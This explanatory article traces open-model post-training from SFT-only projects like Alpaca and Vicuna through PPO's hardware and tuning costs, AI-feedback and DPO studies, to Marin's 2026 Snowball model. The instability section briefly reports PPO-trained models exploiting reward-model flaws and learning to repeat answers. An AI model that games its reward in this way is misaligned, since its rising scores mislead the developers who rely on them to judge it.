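Longpre and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving human feedback out of the Flan Collection. First, far fewer feedback datasets than instruction datasets were public, and those that existed might be specific to one model. Second, instruction tuning alone raised standard benchmark scores and produced open-ended responses that people preferred. Training on feedback had also improved open-ended responses, but it worsened performance on many conventional language tasks, a loss that OpenAI called the "alignment tax".

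The second reason is stronger for academic tasks than for chat assistants, because OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained on the earlier FLAN data. Longpre and colleagues expected feedback to add to the gains from instruction tuning, but they left open how far developers could get without paying people for demonstrations or ratings.

The announcements of Alpaca, Vicuna and the first Dolly model, all from March 2023, do not discuss reinforcement learning. The developers stressed low cost and the need for a model that others could study or own.

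Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, wrote that academics had no easily accessible model close to OpenAI's in ability. To train a model on an academic budget, the team needed a strong base model and good instruction data. They used Meta's LLaMA as the base model and got the data from an OpenAI model. They published the data and the training recipe so other researchers could run controlled experiments.

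LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives a similar motive: open research was held back because OpenAI had not explained how it trained ChatGPT. The Vicuna team built on Alpaca's training scripts. In *Hello Dolly* (2023), Conover, Hayes and colleagues wrote for companies that did not want to send sensitive data to an outside provider. They trained GPT-J, a two-year-old open model, on Alpaca's data.

The table shows how little these runs cost. The figure for Dolly comes from *Mini-Giants*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023). A100s are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres.

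| Model | Base model | Hardware and time | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | LLaMA 7B | 8 A100s, 3 hours | Under $100 |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B | 8 A100s, 1 day | About $300 |
| Dolly 6B | GPT-J 6B | One machine, 30 minutes | Under $30 |

Meta had already paid for the expensive part. Pretraining LLaMA 7B took about 82,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning it into Alpaca took 24.

Early results also gave developers little reason to want more than SFT. In a blind comparison by five of Alpaca's developers, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89 times against the OpenAI model that had written its training data. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that the test was small. Conover and colleagues suggested that much of ChatGPT's improvement might come from instruction data rather than from a better base model, but their own examples support this only in part. Asked for a love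 letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced an invented discussion of Poe's life, while Dolly wrote a letter. But when asked for five science fiction books, Dolly listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

Alpaca and Vicuna also benefited from RLHF without running it, because they were trained on responses from OpenAI models that had been trained with RLHF. Those responses already reflected human preferences. Gudibande and colleagues found that SFT could pass on at least the style of such responses, but much less of the OpenAI models' knowledge.

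#### OpenAssistant's attempt at RLHF

OpenAssistant did try RLHF. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, who built its dataset, argue that a few laboratories had a monopoly on good feedback data. They had volunteers rank replies as well as write them. The project then trained reward models on the rankings and used these models for reinforcement learning. The table compares two of the project's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models. The Elo rating comes from comparisons between chatbots.

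| Test | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, average | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Vicuna Elo rating | 979 | 1,068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The RLHF model's 89-point lead means it would win about 63% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. It was the better chatbot by this measure, but it was worse at coding and about equal on the other two tests. Many users reported that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely.

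Köpf and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's gains were more uniform partly because OpenAI's contractors ranked the outputs of its own SFT model, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked messages written by people. A reward model trained on human messages may be poor at judging the mistakes a language model makes. This supports Longpre and colleagues' concern that feedback data may not suit every model. Demonstrations were easier to reuse. Databricks, for example, trained a different base model on Alpaca's data, which had been written for LLaMA.

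Open feedback data also reflected the people who volunteered. Köpf and colleagues report that 89% of OpenAssistant's annotators identified as male, that their median age was 26, and that a small number of very active users contributed a large share of the data.

### The hardware needed for PPO

SFT trains one model on existing text. RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually needs four models at once: the policy, a frozen reference model, a frozen reward model and a value model. The value model trains alongside the policy and predicts, partway through a response, how much reward the response will earn.

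PPO uses the value model to check whether a response earned a higher reward than expected. If the value model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the response earns 0.9, the difference is 0.5, so PPO makes the response more likely. If the prediction had been 0.95, the same reward would make the response slightly less likely.

According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training a model with the common Adam optimiser takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. The 16 bytes hold the parameter itself, a more precise copy, its gradient, and running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each step. The rough estimates below assume that every model has 7 billion parameters and that training updates all the parameters of the policy and the value model.

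| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| RLVR with GRPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy and value | Reference and reward | 252 GB |

An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, so the models for SFT would fit across two, while those for PPO would need four. These totals leave out activations, which training must keep to calculate gradients, and the extra memory needed to generate text.

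In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that PPO needs more than three times as much memory as SFT. For LLaMA 7B, they estimated that ordinary PPO would need about 220 GB on each 80 GB processor, even with one example at a time. Activations accounted for about 101 GB of this. They didn't run the full version because it would have cost too much.

LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, reduced the memory requirement to 68 GB. Santacroce and colleagues then had all four models share one set of base parameters. The policy and value models each had their own LoRA parameters, and switching these off recovered the reference and reward models. This freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per example from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. Teams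 could therefore run PPO on modest hardware, but only if they were willing to do this engineering.

#### Time spent generating responses

PPO spends much of its time generating responses token by token, which SFT avoids. In Santacroce and colleagues' ordinary LoRA version of PPO, running the models to produce and evaluate responses took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds per example, while updating parameters took 1.5 seconds.

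PPO needs more computation than SFT, even when generation is excluded. For a model with P parameters and a batch of T tokens, an SFT update takes roughly 6PT operations. *Unlocking the Critic* counts 16PT for PPO: 6PT each to update the policy and the value model, and 2PT each to calculate the old probabilities and the predicted rewards. Running a reference model and a reward model of the same size would add 4PT, bringing the total to 20PT, more than three times the SFT figure.

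Such runs still took a lot of compute in 2026. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, 300 steps of PPO took 388 GPU-hours on A100s. That was 16 times as many GPU-hours as Alpaca took, for a smaller model, though the tasks were not comparable. *OPPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight newer GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, using seven for generation and training and one for the reward model.

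### Instability and tuning

More hardware did not guarantee a better model. Santacroce and colleagues compared several LLaMA 7B models on four datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. LoRA-PPO won 50.7% of comparisons on average, and SFT won 48.6%. PPO helped most with summaries, where it won 55.5% and SFT won 46.0%. On Stack Exchange questions, PPO did worse than SFT, and the models often learned to repeat their answers. The researchers say PPO can lower quality by exploiting flaws in the reward model, and that its results vary between implementations.

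Fixes for instability can cause new problems. One method rescales the reward model's scores by their recent average and spread. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports that this keeps the size of the gradient about the same throughout training, so the model keeps changing by large amounts and slowly gets worse in the later stages.

Developers also have more settings to choose with reinforcement learning. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried four learning rates for a reward model, then reported results for five combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for PPO. On AlpacaEval, the resulting models scored between 0.9 points below and 3.4 points above the SFT model. The reward model's scores rose in almost every run, so a rising score did not guarantee a large improvement. DPO gained 14.4 points from the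 same prompts and response pairs. The researchers suggest that PPO did badly partly because they had too little computing power to tune it well.

These problems make RLHF harder to reproduce. An SFT run depends on a fixed dataset and one loss, so another team can repeat it closely if it has the data and the code. In RLHF, the policy generates its own training text, so an early difference between two runs changes the text each one trains on later. The result also depends on the reward model and the value model. But SFT alone does not make a project reproducible. LMSYS, for example, released Vicuna's weights and code but had no plans to release the conversations used to train it.

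### What did open projects lose?

Sharma and colleagues tested whether feedback was worth adding when developers already had access to a strong model. They studied AI feedback, in which a language model compares responses in place of people. A developer with access to GPT-4 can use it to write demonstrations or to pick the better of two responses.

They took about 46,000 single requests from ShareGPT and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. For the version with feedback, they used SFT on 10% of the prompts. For each of the other prompts, the judge compared a response from the teacher with one from the partly trained student. They then used DPO to train the student on the results of these comparisons. The version without feedback used SFT on all the prompts.

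| Teacher for SFT | Judge for feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Usually more than 10 points better |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 feedback, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than GPT-4 as teacher alone |

The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from using a stronger model as the judge than as the teacher. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 could only choose between responses that were usually worse than its own, whereas a student taught by GPT-4 could imitate better responses directly.

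The result is more convincing because the test design favoured feedback. The same model acted as judge in training and in the final evaluation, so DPO trained the student to produce answers that this judge prefers, yet SFT still did as well or better.

In another experiment relevant to Longpre and colleagues' concern about model-specific feedback, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data they had built for Llama 7B and Mistral 7B.

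| Model trained | Llama's preference data | Mistral's preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The base model mattered far more than the source of the data. This suggests that preference data can transfer between models better than OpenAssistant's results imply. However, one response in every pair came from the same teacher, so the two datasets had a good deal in common.

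#### Where the result applies

The study is good evidence about open projects in 2023, which had weak student models and access to much stronger teachers. It is weaker evidence about RLHF with human raters. People often find it easier to choose a good response than to write one, and paid writers may not put in the effort that a detailed answer needs. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against applying their result to human feedback. With a language model, a comparison can even cost more than a demonstration, because the model has to read both responses.

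The experiments used base models from 2023 and early 2024, measured instruction following with one test, and limited each prompt and its response to a combined 512 tokens. SFT on a stronger model's responses also does not help developers who have no access to such a model, or whose provider forbids training on its outputs.

Later open recipes show that feedback can still improve a model after demonstrations have stopped helping. Olmo 3's reasoning model got worse with more SFT on a strong model's responses but improved when DPO trained it to prefer such responses to a weak model's. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' earlier result, because their students were base models with a great deal to learn from GPT-4, while the Olmo model had already been through extensive SFT on reasoning traces. Tülu 3's recipe also kept both preference training and RLVR after SFT.

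Open projects therefore seem to have lost little by starting with SFT while they were far behind the models they imitated. But they depended on those models for the quality of the responses, and on the models' developers for permission to use the responses.

### Cheaper ways to use feedback

DPO, published in 2023, removed most of the engineering obstacles to preference training because it needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training. By the estimate above, its models need only about an eighth more memory than SFT's. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) report in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that DPO matched or beat PPO on tasks such as summarisation and controlling the sentiment of a text.

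AI feedback reduced the need for human raters at about the same time. Zephyr and Tülu 2, two open models from late 2023, combined SFT on generated responses with training on AI preferences. This eased the shortage of feedback data, but the preferences came from a proprietary model.

RLVR went further by replacing both human and AI judges with an automatic check. A mathematics problem with a known answer can be used to reward any number of attempts by any model, so the data are not tied to one model's responses. GRPO also removes the need for a value model by comparing responses with one another. The main remaining computational demand is generating responses, which RLVR needs as much as PPO does.

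Open software made these methods easier to try. Santacroce and colleagues built their experiments on DeepSpeed-Chat, and *OPPO* describes the PPO code in TRL, another open library, as widely adopted. Later frameworks such as SkyRL gave teams a starting point for larger systems.

### Open post-training in late 2026

Marin, an open research project, shows how far open recipes have moved from SFT alone. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced Snowball on 29 October 2026. The model has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained over 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and decisions behind each one.

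The released version comes from a chain of 14 models linked by SFT, RLVR, preference optimisation and merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one. Each generation was better overall, but most of the models got worse on some benchmarks. Adding a stage can therefore make a model worse in some respects, so developers need broad tests to decide which versions to keep.

Feuer estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and about as good as GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One outside researcher used a form of SFT to make Snowball better at tasks in a computer terminal, and another helped build the reinforcement learning system.

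The problems Feuer describes resemble those of 2023. Open reinforcement learning frameworks are less mature than those of the leading laboratories, and very little good reinforcement learning data is public. Some newer companies buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build their own systems. Marin, which has non-profit funding, built its own software on top of two open frameworks, SkyRL and Harbor.

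Open projects now lack training environments more than they lack human rankings. To train a model to repair software, for example, developers need realistic faults, a safe place for the model to run code, and tests that recognise a correct repair. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists open environments of this kind among the field's most neglected research questions.

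Cost is becoming a bigger obstacle again. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert warned that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. One reason is that each attempt at a task now takes far longer. The talk includes figures from one day of a Microsoft training run, in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Many tasks also need a language model to grade the result, which raises the cost further. Lambert thinks the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.
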